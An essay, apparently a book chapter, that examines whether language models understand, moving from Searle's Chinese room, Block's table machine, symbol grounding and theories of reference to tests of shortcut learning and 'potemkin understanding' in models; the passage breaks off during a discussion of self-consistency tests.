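In the "brain simulator reply", the program copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. Its defenders argue that anyone who denies that the program understands must also deny that the speaker does. Searle responds by having the man in the room operate water pipes connected like the speaker's neurons. The man looks up which valves to open, water runs through the pipes as signals run through the brain, and Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation lacks the brain's power to produce mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm can't make anyone wet.

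Whether the rainstorm is a fair comparison depends on what understanding is. Simulated rain is not wet, but a machine that simulates adding two numbers produces a real sum. Searle says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", where intentionality means being about something. He thinks understanding is more like rain, while his critics think it is more like addition. The pipe example doesn't settle which view is right, and Searle does not say which properties of the brain give it the power to understand. He leaves it as an empirical question whether other materials could have the same power.

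### Two rule books

Following rules for counting is actually counting, just as following rules for addition is actually adding, whether or not the same is true of understanding. Suppose the people outside the room pass in poems and ask whether each is a five-character quatrain, a classical Chinese verse form with four lines of five characters each, leaving aside its rules about tone and rhyme. One rule book tells the man to count the characters in every line, and to hand out one symbol if he finds four lines of five and a different symbol if he doesn't. Another tells him to look for the character for "moon", which often appears in such poems, and to answer yes whenever he finds it.

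He understands no Chinese with either book. But with the counting book his answer changes when someone adds a character to a line, and stays the same when someone replaces the moon with a car. With the moon book it is the other way round.

Searle's argument applies equally to both books, because a person could follow either without understanding anything. If it succeeds, it shows that an answer can depend on the grounds of a description without any understanding, but it doesn't show that a machine's answers fail to depend on those grounds. Dismissing a language model as "just a Chinese room" therefore leaves open which book it uses, and so does refuting Searle. If the systems reply is right, the room might understand Chinese, but the reply's defenders would hardly say that a room with the moon book understands what a quatrain is.

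Searle says in a note that understanding involves both having certain mental states and those states being true or valid, and that he is discussing only the first. The weak requirement, that the answer depends on the grounds, has more to do with getting things right than with having mental states. His argument bears more directly on the strong requirement, that whoever answers also recognises the grounds as reasons. Like the magazine clerk, the man with the counting book does not treat the count as a reason for any judgement. A defender of the systems reply can still ask whether the system treats it as one.

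The example is easy for the room because the characters to be counted are on the paper, but the bacillus that makes "has angina" true of a patient is not. Any rule book could direct the man only to reports of it.

### Understanding and consciousness

Searle's 1980 paper is mainly about understanding and intentionality. By 1990 he was asking whether a machine could have conscious thoughts, and he insisted that the brain's biochemistry causes consciousness. In 2010 he wrote that the Chinese room had shown that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the original argument does not directly support this change, which reflects how closely he had come to connect understanding with consciousness. He had already argued in the early 1990s that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. On this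 view, a sleeping person can still have beliefs, but a system that could never be conscious cannot understand anything.

The thought experiment arguably relied on consciousness from the beginning. Searle introduces it to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory says. The man's evidence that he doesn't understand Chinese is that the symbols mean nothing to him. A reader who finds this decisive probably already assumes that anyone who understood would notice.

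Other people distinguish understanding from consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they might hold that a program could produce understanding without consciousness. They might also hold that a sophisticated robot could have a dog's level of consciousness, with desires and beliefs, without understanding language.

Suppose two philosophers watch the man use the counting book. One thinks understanding requires consciousness, and says that nothing in the room understands the question because nobody there is aware of what it means. The other thinks understanding doesn't require consciousness, and that the whole system might understand the question. They can still agree that the answer depends on the number of characters, and both would check this by adding a character and seeing whether the answer changes.

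Blindsight is a human example. People with this condition have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in some region of their visual field. Yet when researchers press them to guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, some are right far more often than they would be by chance. Researchers disagree about whether these people have some faint experience of the line, but they don't have to resolve this to show that the guesses depend on the line's direction.

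### A machine with every answer written down

Searle's argument does not distinguish good rule books from bad ones. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that such differences are what matter. He set out to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

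Block imagined a large and clever team listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list would be enormous but finite, because words and time are limited. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

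The machine would reply sensibly to anything, so by the definition it would be intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to the programmers. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He rules out only processes that are too simple, such as searching a list, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

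Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal process. Block had considered one limit on that behaviour, the machine's inability to discuss news from after the team finished its list, and replied that an intelligent castaway could not discuss such news either.

Suppose the machine had only one task, classifying short poems. Its table would have a row for every possible short poem, and the programmers would have correctly counted the syllables in each and written "haiku" or "not haiku" beside it. This table would never make a mistake. It would even accept the printer poem and reject the blossom poem. On the earlier measure, the syllable pattern would have an effect of 1 and the season word an effect of 0.

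Yet the machine only compares the poem with its rows, letter by letter, until one matches, and no step in this has to do with syllables. An extra syllable sends it to a different row, but so does an extra comma. The blossom poem gets "not haiku" because a programmer wrote that in its row. If she had written "haiku" by mistake, the machine would have printed that and still rejected every other poem with the same fault. Its answers always match the grounds, but it gives none of them because of the grounds. The weak requirement therefore has to concern how a system arrives at its answers, and a complete record of the answers would not settle whether the system meets it.

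The ring buyer's judgement about gold depends on the grounds through the assayer, who tests the ring the buyer is holding. The machine's answers don't depend on the grounds through its programmers in this way, because no question put to the machine ever reaches them. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which carries the question to the person who thinks up the reply. He also points out that the same machine could in principle come about by a cosmic accident, and its answers would then be exactly the same even though nobody had ever counted a syllable.

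### Could a language model be such a table?

Block knew that his machine was impossibly large. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block arbitrarily supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He thought the machine's size was irrelevant to his argument, because a definition of intelligence fails if an unintelligent machine could satisfy it even in principle. But the size matters a good deal for the language models that people use.

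Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of a haiku, is

50,000^20 = (5 × 10^4)^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93,

or about 10^94. A model with a trillion parameters, as engineers call the weights, has 10^12 of them. Even if each could hold a whole string together with its answer, the model would cover only one string in 10^82. Most of these strings are gibberish, of course, so consider Block's low figure for sensible sentences instead. A table of 10^15 single sentences would already need a thousand entries per parameter, and there are 10^30 ways to follow one such sentence with another. The training text could not fill the table anyway. Ten trillion tokens of text contain at most ten trillion different strings of 20 consecutive tokens, so almost none of the possible strings appear in it.

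So no language model is a complete table. Millière and Buckner reach the same conclusion from studies of trained models. The models memorise some of their training text word for word, but they also write things that the text does not contain, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

A model must therefore treat many different strings alike, but the calculation doesn't show what those strings have in common. They might share a syllable count, since one short counting procedure applies to every possible poem. But the model could also answer "haiku" whenever a season word appears. That rule applies to any poem too and needs only a list of words, and such shortcuts save as much space as definitions do, often more.

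A model could also memorise the answers when there are few cases. It could easily store "odd" or "even" for each of the 1,000 whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a test using only these numbers could not show whether it looks at the last digit. There are far too many 40-digit numbers to store. Similarly, a model might get famous haiku right because its training text says they are haiku, which would tell us little about whether it could classify a poem written this morning.

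Block noticed that a machine that only had to do as well as most people would not need the full table. It might combine a relatively small store of conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Such a hybrid is a more realistic worry about language models than the full table. Millière and Buckner describe a similar sceptical position, that models do well with cases sufficiently like those in their training text and become unreliable further away. A tester could find out whether a particular model judges haiku in this way by giving it unpublished poems that look nothing like the usual ones, or by examining the procedure inside it.

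## Whether text alone can put a model in touch with the grounds

Anyone who wants to know how a model judges haiku can type in a new poem, and the whole poem reaches the model. Nobody can type in a blackberry. Whether the berry is ripe depends on its colour, softness and sweetness, and a model that has only ever received text has met none of these. Many critics conclude that such a model can't respond to what makes most descriptions true, however well it answers. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

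1. A model trained only on text meets nothing but words and relations among words.
2. What makes a description true is usually not a word or a relation among words.
3. A system can respond only to what it meets.
4. Therefore, for most descriptions, such a model can respond only to signals, namely the words that usually accompany the facts.

Critics seldom spell out the claim that a system can respond only to what it encounters. Taken literally, the claim would rule out much human knowledge, since nobody alive has encountered the year 1750 or the inside of the sun.

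### A dictionary, an octopus and a bat

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word is defined only by other Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but a learner with no first language would have no way to work out what any of the words meant.

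Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models with a story about an octopus (retold in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. It can't see the islands, but it notices which messages tend to follow which, and in time it can imitate one of the islanders. It can even keep up a conversation about trees without ever having seen one. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't reply sensibly, because it has no earlier messages about catapults to imitate.

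Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they point out that it might do more than imitate. Scientists infer what microscopic things are like from patterns they can observe, and a clever enough octopus could likewise infer what the world is like from the messages it receives. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 study in which Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks' internal activity came to track the probable state of that process, although they had received only its output. This falls far short of showing that a model can understand catapults, but it shows that training on sequences can produce a response to something behind them. The octopus also has much less evidence about the world than a real model does, because it has only two castaways' small talk, while the model has trillions of words that include engineering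 manuals.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge that Sita said something false, and they conclude that "bat" meant the animal because that is what she intended. They extend this to all words, since sounds and marks have no meaning of their own. Even "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain.

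Sita can mean the animal without putting her intention into words, as long as a thought about the animal led her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that nothing in a model plays the role of that thought. Tokens often do not match meaningful units of language. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as standing for language. And "bat" enters the network as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or cricket.

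The word "bat" has the same vector for both meanings only when it enters the network. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer then updates a word's vector based on the words before it. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the example of "bank", which is represented differently in talk of rivers and talk of money. A model could therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these could lead to different answers. It is harder to say whether such a state amounts to an intention, but the shared initial vector doesn't rule that out.

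Even if the outputs are meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from them. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly, will naturally supply the right meaning and gain a true belief. But this works regularly only if the outputs are regularly true when read that way, and their meaninglessness doesn't explain why they would be. Outputs can depend on the facts without any intention behind them, just as the height of the liquid in a thermometer depends on the temperature.

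They do have an argument about what a model's outputs depend on. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but a wildly different interpretation, and whose writings have the same statistics as English writings. A model trained on those writings would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that a model's outputs are sensitive to statistical stand-ins and not to what makes text intelligible.

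This shows that text alone doesn't determine what its words are about, but not that a model's outputs are independent of the facts. The statistics of the text depend on the facts. If ripe blackberries were yellow, people would have written about yellow blackberries. Keeping the text the same while changing what it is about is like clamping the liquid in a thermometer while heating the room. The reading wouldn't change, but that wouldn't show that a working thermometer's reading is independent of temperature.

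### Where the grounds lie

A model can judge a case by its grounds only if its training has made it respond to the right features and its input conveys those features in the case at hand. How far text can meet these conditions depends on the description.

Sometimes the grounds are in the text. Syllables are a matter of sound, but the spelling of an English word nearly always settles how many it has. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and one can often tell this from its form alone. "All herons are birds, and all birds have wings, so all herons have wings" stays valid if one replaces "herons" with a made-up word.

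Form on the page can mislead, though. "All bats are mammals, and Sita keeps a bat with her cricket pads, so Sita keeps a mammal with her cricket pads" looks valid but changes the meaning of "bat" halfway through. A model needs the words "cricket pads" to detect the change, and those words are also on the page. Words and the relations among them make descriptions like these true, so the argument from text does not apply to them.

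In other cases the text describes the grounds. People commit the sunk cost fallacy when they carry on with something because of what they have already spent on it and can't get back. Suppose Maria buys a concert ticket for £60 and then catches a cold. She would rather stay at home, but she goes because she doesn't want to waste the money. Her reason for going makes this a sunk cost fallacy, and the text includes that reason. In another version, she goes because she loves the band and expects to enjoy herself despite the cold. The ticket still costs £60, but she no longer commits the fallacy. The text contains everything a model needs to tell the two versions apart.

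If Maria is fictional, she has no reasons beyond those the story gives her. If a friend is reporting what a real Maria did, the model's verdict depends on the friend's honesty as much as a human reader's would. The ring buyer's judgement about gold depends on the assayer in much the same way.

Musker and Pavlick (2023) tested a model on cases of this kind, as Goldstein and Levinstein report. According to one psychological theory, whether people call something a mop depends on why someone made it, what its user wants, how it is built and what the user does with it. In one story, Jane makes an object from a bundle of thick cloth and a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill, and John later presses the cloth end against some spilled water. Other stories compromise one of these factors. For example, someone tries to write with an object designed as a pencil and fails.

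GPT-4 responded much as people had. Compromising any factor made it less inclined to apply the word, and the object's structure and the user's action mattered more than the object's history and the user's goal. Musker and Pavlick had only the model's answers as evidence, so they did not conclude that it reasons about causes as people do. But its answers did vary with features that help to make something a mop, even though it had only verbal descriptions of the objects.

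Sometimes text gives only indirect evidence of the grounds. The spelling of "bough" doesn't show whether it rhymes with "cow" or "cough". But poets use it in rhymes and dictionaries transcribe it, so a model could learn the answer without ever hearing the word. It would be relying on signals, though very good ones, and what it learned would hold wherever the word appeared.

A model's training text contains nothing about the particular blackberry a user picked this morning. The model may have learned that ripe blackberries are soft and rather dull, while shiny ones are often still sour, but it can't apply this knowledge if the user says only that it is August and the berry looks nice. A botanist given the same description over the telephone couldn't tell whether the berry was ripe either, and no one would infer that she doesn't know what "ripe" means.

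### What images and tools change

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, describes a test of GPT-3, which accepted only text. When the tester asks for a description of the colour green, the model generates a reply that green is refreshing, vibrant and often associated with nature. The tester then holds two objects up to the screen, asks which is green, and gets the same reply. Schlangen calls the test profoundly unfair, since the model had no visual input.

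Many current models accept images, so a photograph of the two objects would show them the objects' colours. A photograph of the blackberry would show whether its skin is dull, though not whether it is soft. Tools can supply other features, such as the temperature from a weather station. Goldstein and Levinstein call the objection from missing senses fragile because, even if it succeeds, it applies only to models that receive nothing but text.

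Access to a feature doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, cites several studies of models that also accept pictures or sounds, in which text dominates their output and the other inputs have too little influence. Suppose a model is shown a green banana and calls it yellow because the bananas in its training text usually were. The colour is in its input, but the model relies on a signal instead. Keshet takes such failures to support the view that a model's words have only the meaning people give them. They better support the narrower conclusion that particular models rely on the wrong features in particular cases, which a tester can identify.

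### Borrowed reference, inference and structure

Defenders of text-only models also deny that words need direct contact with things. The best-known reply is that a model can inherit what its words refer to from the people who wrote its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), whose argument Hattiangadi and Schoubye set out, give the example of Lucy, who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from an unreliable website that says he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false, because Gödel proved it. But her claim is still about Peano, since she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model also gets its words from people who use them to refer to things, so its words come with a history of meaningful use.

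Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor, so borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, and they see no clear argument that models lack it.

Cappelen and Dever (2021) do not require the intention. On their view, a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this picks out the wrong person when many people share a name. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of a model's information about the name, the model would be referring to the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score.

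Even if a model can inherit reference, that settles only what its words refer to. Lucy refers to Peano but is wrong about him, and Putnam could use "elm" and "beech" without being able to tell the trees apart. A model's word "ripe" might mean what everyone else's does, and the model might still be wrong about every berry.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the link between slamming and doors, and the other on a link between Benny and doors. The models' causal connection to the text doesn't favour either link, but only the first link supports predicting "door" when Annie does the slamming.

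Goldstein and Levinstein allow for looser causal links too. Falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so the barometer can represent the storm even though the storm didn't cause the reading. This may be enough for representation. But the barometer responds to the pressure, which is a signal of the storm, so it would give the same reading if the pressure fell and no storm came.

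Another reply is that a word's meaning lies, at least partly, in the inferences people make with it. With "and", for example, anyone who accepts that it is cold and accepts that it is wet may infer that it is cold and wet, and from that may infer either part. On this view, a model whose use of "and" follows this pattern means what everyone else means by the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern by switching on only when both its inputs are on. The pattern amounts to "and" only if the things joined are claims, and they have argued that a model makes none.

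Arai and Tsugawa think that Brandom's account of meaning as inference suits language models, but they accept that it leaves a text-only model cut off from the facts. They say that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it. Changing that one sentence might not be enough, since recipes and fairy tales would still mention red apples. But a thorough forger could deceive the model, just as false books about a distant country could deceive a reader who never went there, though the reader, unlike the model, could go and check. Mastering inference may be all a model needs for "valid argument", because the grounds for calling an argument valid are facts about what follows from what. With "ripe", a model can infer that a berry won't keep for long if it is ripe, but it can't determine by inference alone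 whether the berry is ripe.

A third reply is based on structure. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples of how to name the 1's direction. After seeing examples of only northerly and easterly directions, the model could also name southerly and westerly ones. It also handled grids of new sizes and grids whose directions the researchers had rotated. In a similar test with colours, after seeing shades of red matched to numerical colour codes, it could work out codes for blues. Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour scale to control for models that had memorised a chart. Other researchers have recovered rough maps of the world from a model's internal activity.

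Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone can't settle what a word refers to, because different sets of things can stand in the same relations. If every colour traded places with its opposite on a colour wheel, each would keep the same neighbours. Something else has to connect the relations to particular things. In the experiments, GPT-3 had evidently learned from text how directions and colours relate to one another, and a handful of examples connected those relations to the grids and codes it was given.

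### Five positions on meaning

Søgaard sorts the parties to this debate by whether they think a model has inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and whether they think it has referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | What would secure reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | No | Nothing in current models |
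| Inference only | Yes | No | Nothing in current models |
| Structure | Yes | Yes | Similarity between the model's internal organisation and the world |
| Community | Yes | Yes | The history of the words in its training text |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only for chatbots | Training on feedback from people |

Searle, and Bender and Koller, hold that models have only form, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument places them in this group too. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) grant models inference but not reference. Søgaard defended the structural view in earlier work. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Cappelen and Dever, appeal to the linguistic community. Butlin (2021) and Mollo and Millière (2023) attribute reference only to chatbots. Søgaard now proposes a sixth position that combines structure and community. He suggests that structure may fix the meaning of colour words, and that names depend more on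 the community.

Søgaard suspects that the dispute over whether models have form or inference is partly verbal, since people draw the line between them in different places. On reference, he points out that researchers have matched words across languages without any example translations, by aligning the internal organisation of separately trained systems. He argues that this would be impossible if each system had learned only relations within its own language. Similar methods link language models to image models and to recordings of brain activity. He calls this "weak" reference because it connects words to other representations of the world, not to the world itself.

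Søgaard argues against the chatbots-only view by imagining a model already so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its weights. On that view, the model would refer to things only after the training, even though it would be identical before and after. Søgaard finds this absurd. People who think that history fixes reference might disagree, since photographs of identical twins can look exactly alike and still be of different people.

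The example shows that this settles little about haiku. Two models with the same weights do the same calculation on the same poem, so either both count its syllables or neither does, whatever their words refer to. Søgaard himself says that the choice between form and inference is unrelated to whether a model has learned accidental correlations or causally relevant features.

### Commitment and answerability

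Some critics would deny that a model responds to a reason as a reason, even if it accepts photographs and its words mean what everyone else's do. On Brandom's account, people who make a claim commit themselves to it and may have to answer for it, and these critics think a model can do neither.

Schlangen distinguishes conforming to a norm from participating in it. A program that prints "there is a tiger" whenever it receives a picture of a tiger conforms to a norm for using the word. A participant treats the norm as something people ought to follow, and can therefore appeal to it or dispute it. If a friend insists the animal is a leopard, a participant can point out that leopards have spots and this one has stripes.

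Such corrections are routine in conversation. Schlangen cites a study across several languages in which people tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In another study, about half of what children aged 12 to 18 months tried to say led to a repair. People sometimes argue about the norm itself, as when the United States Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit.

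One could object that a sufficiently accurate system would never need correcting, so there would be no difference between conforming and participating. Schlangen replies that this assumes there is a single correct set of norms that a system could learn from the data. Gardeners don't agree on what counts as a weed. His reply is convincing for "weed", since people are still deciding what the grounds are, but less so for "odd number", whose definition is settled.

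Fenoglio's version of the objection, in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), does not depend on how well a model performs. He argues that only people enforce standards of correctness for its outputs and answer for the consequences, and that an output counts for something in a conversation only if people take it up. On this account, undertaking a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge one's claims, impose sanctions and withdraw one's right to make claims. Fenoglio says explicitly that no behaviour could show that a system meets this test. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

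Keshet reaches a similar conclusion about moral responsibility. A thermometer that gives the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, he says, but has not made a mistake. He thinks a language model may likewise write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking a promise, without regarding either statement as binding.

Arai and Tsugawa reply that developers train chatbots on people's feedback. They interpret negative feedback as the kind of sanction that upholds a community's norms. But by that reasoning, von Osten's carrots would have made Clever Hans a participant in arithmetic. The carrots affected when Hans stopped tapping, but he could not dispute or defend a sum. Brandom also warns against reducing what is correct to what someone tends to do. Arai and Tsugawa suggest in response that the same practice can look like a set of norms from the inside and a set of tendencies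 from the outside, and they leave open whether models are rational in Brandom's sense.

A better reply uses Schlangen's own criterion, that participation shows in the ability to appeal to standards when challenged. Chatbots now at least appear to do this. Suppose a chatbot withdraws the word "haiku" only when a user points out a real fault in the syllable count. A program that only prints captions can't do this. If people show what they treat as a reason by what they infer, defend and retract, then consistent behaviour like this is some evidence that the chatbot treats the syllable count as a reason. Keshet would call this behaviour statistical selection, but to infer from that description that it is nothing more would be the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against.

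Fenoglio's version avoids this reply but faces another difficulty. A six-year-old who counts on her fingers and says that a poem has one syllable too many seems to treat the extra syllable as a reason, although adults answer for nearly everything she does. Fenoglio could say that the child's teachers already hold her to her claims and are gradually bringing her into the practice. But they do this because she can give reasons and correct herself, and they would not do it with a parrot. Among people, then, standing tends to follow ability, and a test that no ability could help anyone pass loses that connection.

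Regardless of who is right about standing, the objection concerns only the strong requirement that whoever gives an answer also recognises the defining features as reasons for it. Keshet grants that people can assess outputs as correct or incorrect without holding the system accountable for them. Fenoglio's three conditions apply equally to a model that counts syllables and to one that looks for blossoms, so an editor can't use them to tell which of the two she has bought. If her publisher made the model formally answerable for its verdicts, with a public record of its errors and a rule for withdrawing its authority after too many, the model might gain the kind of position Fenoglio has in mind. It would still accept and reject the same poems as before, for the same causes.

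## Tests that pull signals and defining features apart

An editor who wants to know how her model judges haiku will learn more from contrast cases, like the printer and blossom poems, than from a random sample of submissions. Few people submit such poems, so she will probably have to write them herself.

Most tests in machine learning resemble the random sample. Researchers train a model on most of a large set of examples and test it on the rest, so the test contains the same coincidences as the training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it could have been using shape,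 position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. Some networks recognise cows on grass but not cows on a beach. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. More data doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut, because most cows in a larger collection of photographs will still be on grass.

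Contrast cases expose a shortcut only if the tester thought of it. Varying the size of the stars and moons would catch a network that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on position. A good score therefore rules out only shortcuts based on the signals the tester varied.

### Sentences made of the same words

An early set of contrast cases for language tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. In both pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second, so a model that outputs "yes" whenever the words overlap in this way will get the first pair right and the second wrong.

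McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned this shortcut from a widely used training set. The shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 examples in the set and the wrong one for only 261. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could handle them with another shortcut.

The researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs to test three related shortcuts, which fail on half of the pairs. One is word overlap. Another is accepting any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, such as "the actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The third is accepting any complete grammatical unit from the first sentence, such as "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

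All four models tested, including BERT, then the leading model, scored high on the ordinary test. They were also nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so scores near zero suggest that the models were consistently following the shortcut and were not merely unsure.

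BERT scored 39 per cent on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0 per cent when the second sentence swapped who did what to whom. Yet other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training examples caused much of the problem, and adding examples like their own reduced the errors. A model may therefore have the information it needs to apply a description correctly but not use that information.

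These models are far weaker than current chatbots, so their scores are little evidence of what chatbots do now. But researchers can also ask chatbots to explain a concept in words and compare the explanation with how the chatbots use the concept.

### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It also recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to question whether exams written for people are good tests of models.

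They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every poem. The right questions can therefore rule out all the likely misunderstandings.

To make this precise, they take all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to every other string. Call the correct interpretation *c*, and let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings that satisfies the following condition:

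if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

A person who classifies every string in the keystone set correctly must have the correct interpretation. Suppose people only ever take "haiku" to mean a poem in 5-7-5 form, a poem in 5-8-5 form or any poem of three lines. The table shows whether the printer and blossom poems count as haiku under each of these interpretations, and under a stranger one that no person would have.

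| Interpretation of "haiku" | Printer poem | Blossom poem |
|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 |
| Any three lines | 1 | 1 |
| Any poem about an office | 1 | 0 |

The two poems together form a keystone set, though neither would be enough alone, because only a person with the correct interpretation will accept the printer poem and reject the blossom poem. But a machine that accepts only poems about offices will also judge both correctly, without counting syllables.

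Mancoridis and colleagues would say this machine has potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only facades. The machine gets every string in the keystone set right but has the wrong interpretation. Each string it gets wrong, such as a perfect haiku about a frog, is a "potemkin". An exam that works for people is a valid test of models if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do.

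To find out how often potemkins occur, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary, such as "haiku" and "slant rhyme". Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and then set three kinds of task:

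- classify an example, by saying whether it is a true instance of the concept;
- generate an example that meets certain conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and containing the word "gravity";
- edit an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is how often a model failed at these tasks for concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" will be wrong half the time, so doubling gives it a rate of 1. They did not double the rates for the other two tasks, where guessing would rarely succeed.

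| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate | 0.40 | about 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | about 40% |

The scaling makes it easy to compare a model with guessing. A value of 0.55 means that the models classified about 72.5 per cent of the examples correctly, but a reader could mistake it for an error rate and think they misclassified more than half.

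Failure rates also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9 per cent of the game theory examples and 41 per cent of the examples of psychological biases. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but only about 18 per cent of those on biases. The generation figures are rough because each model generated just one example per concept.

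### Do models agree with themselves?

A model might consistently apply a mistaken interpretation, like the person who always writes 5-8-5 haiku. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. They then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether each example was an instance of the concept. They doubled the rate of disagreement so that 0 meant perfect consistency and 1 meant guessing.

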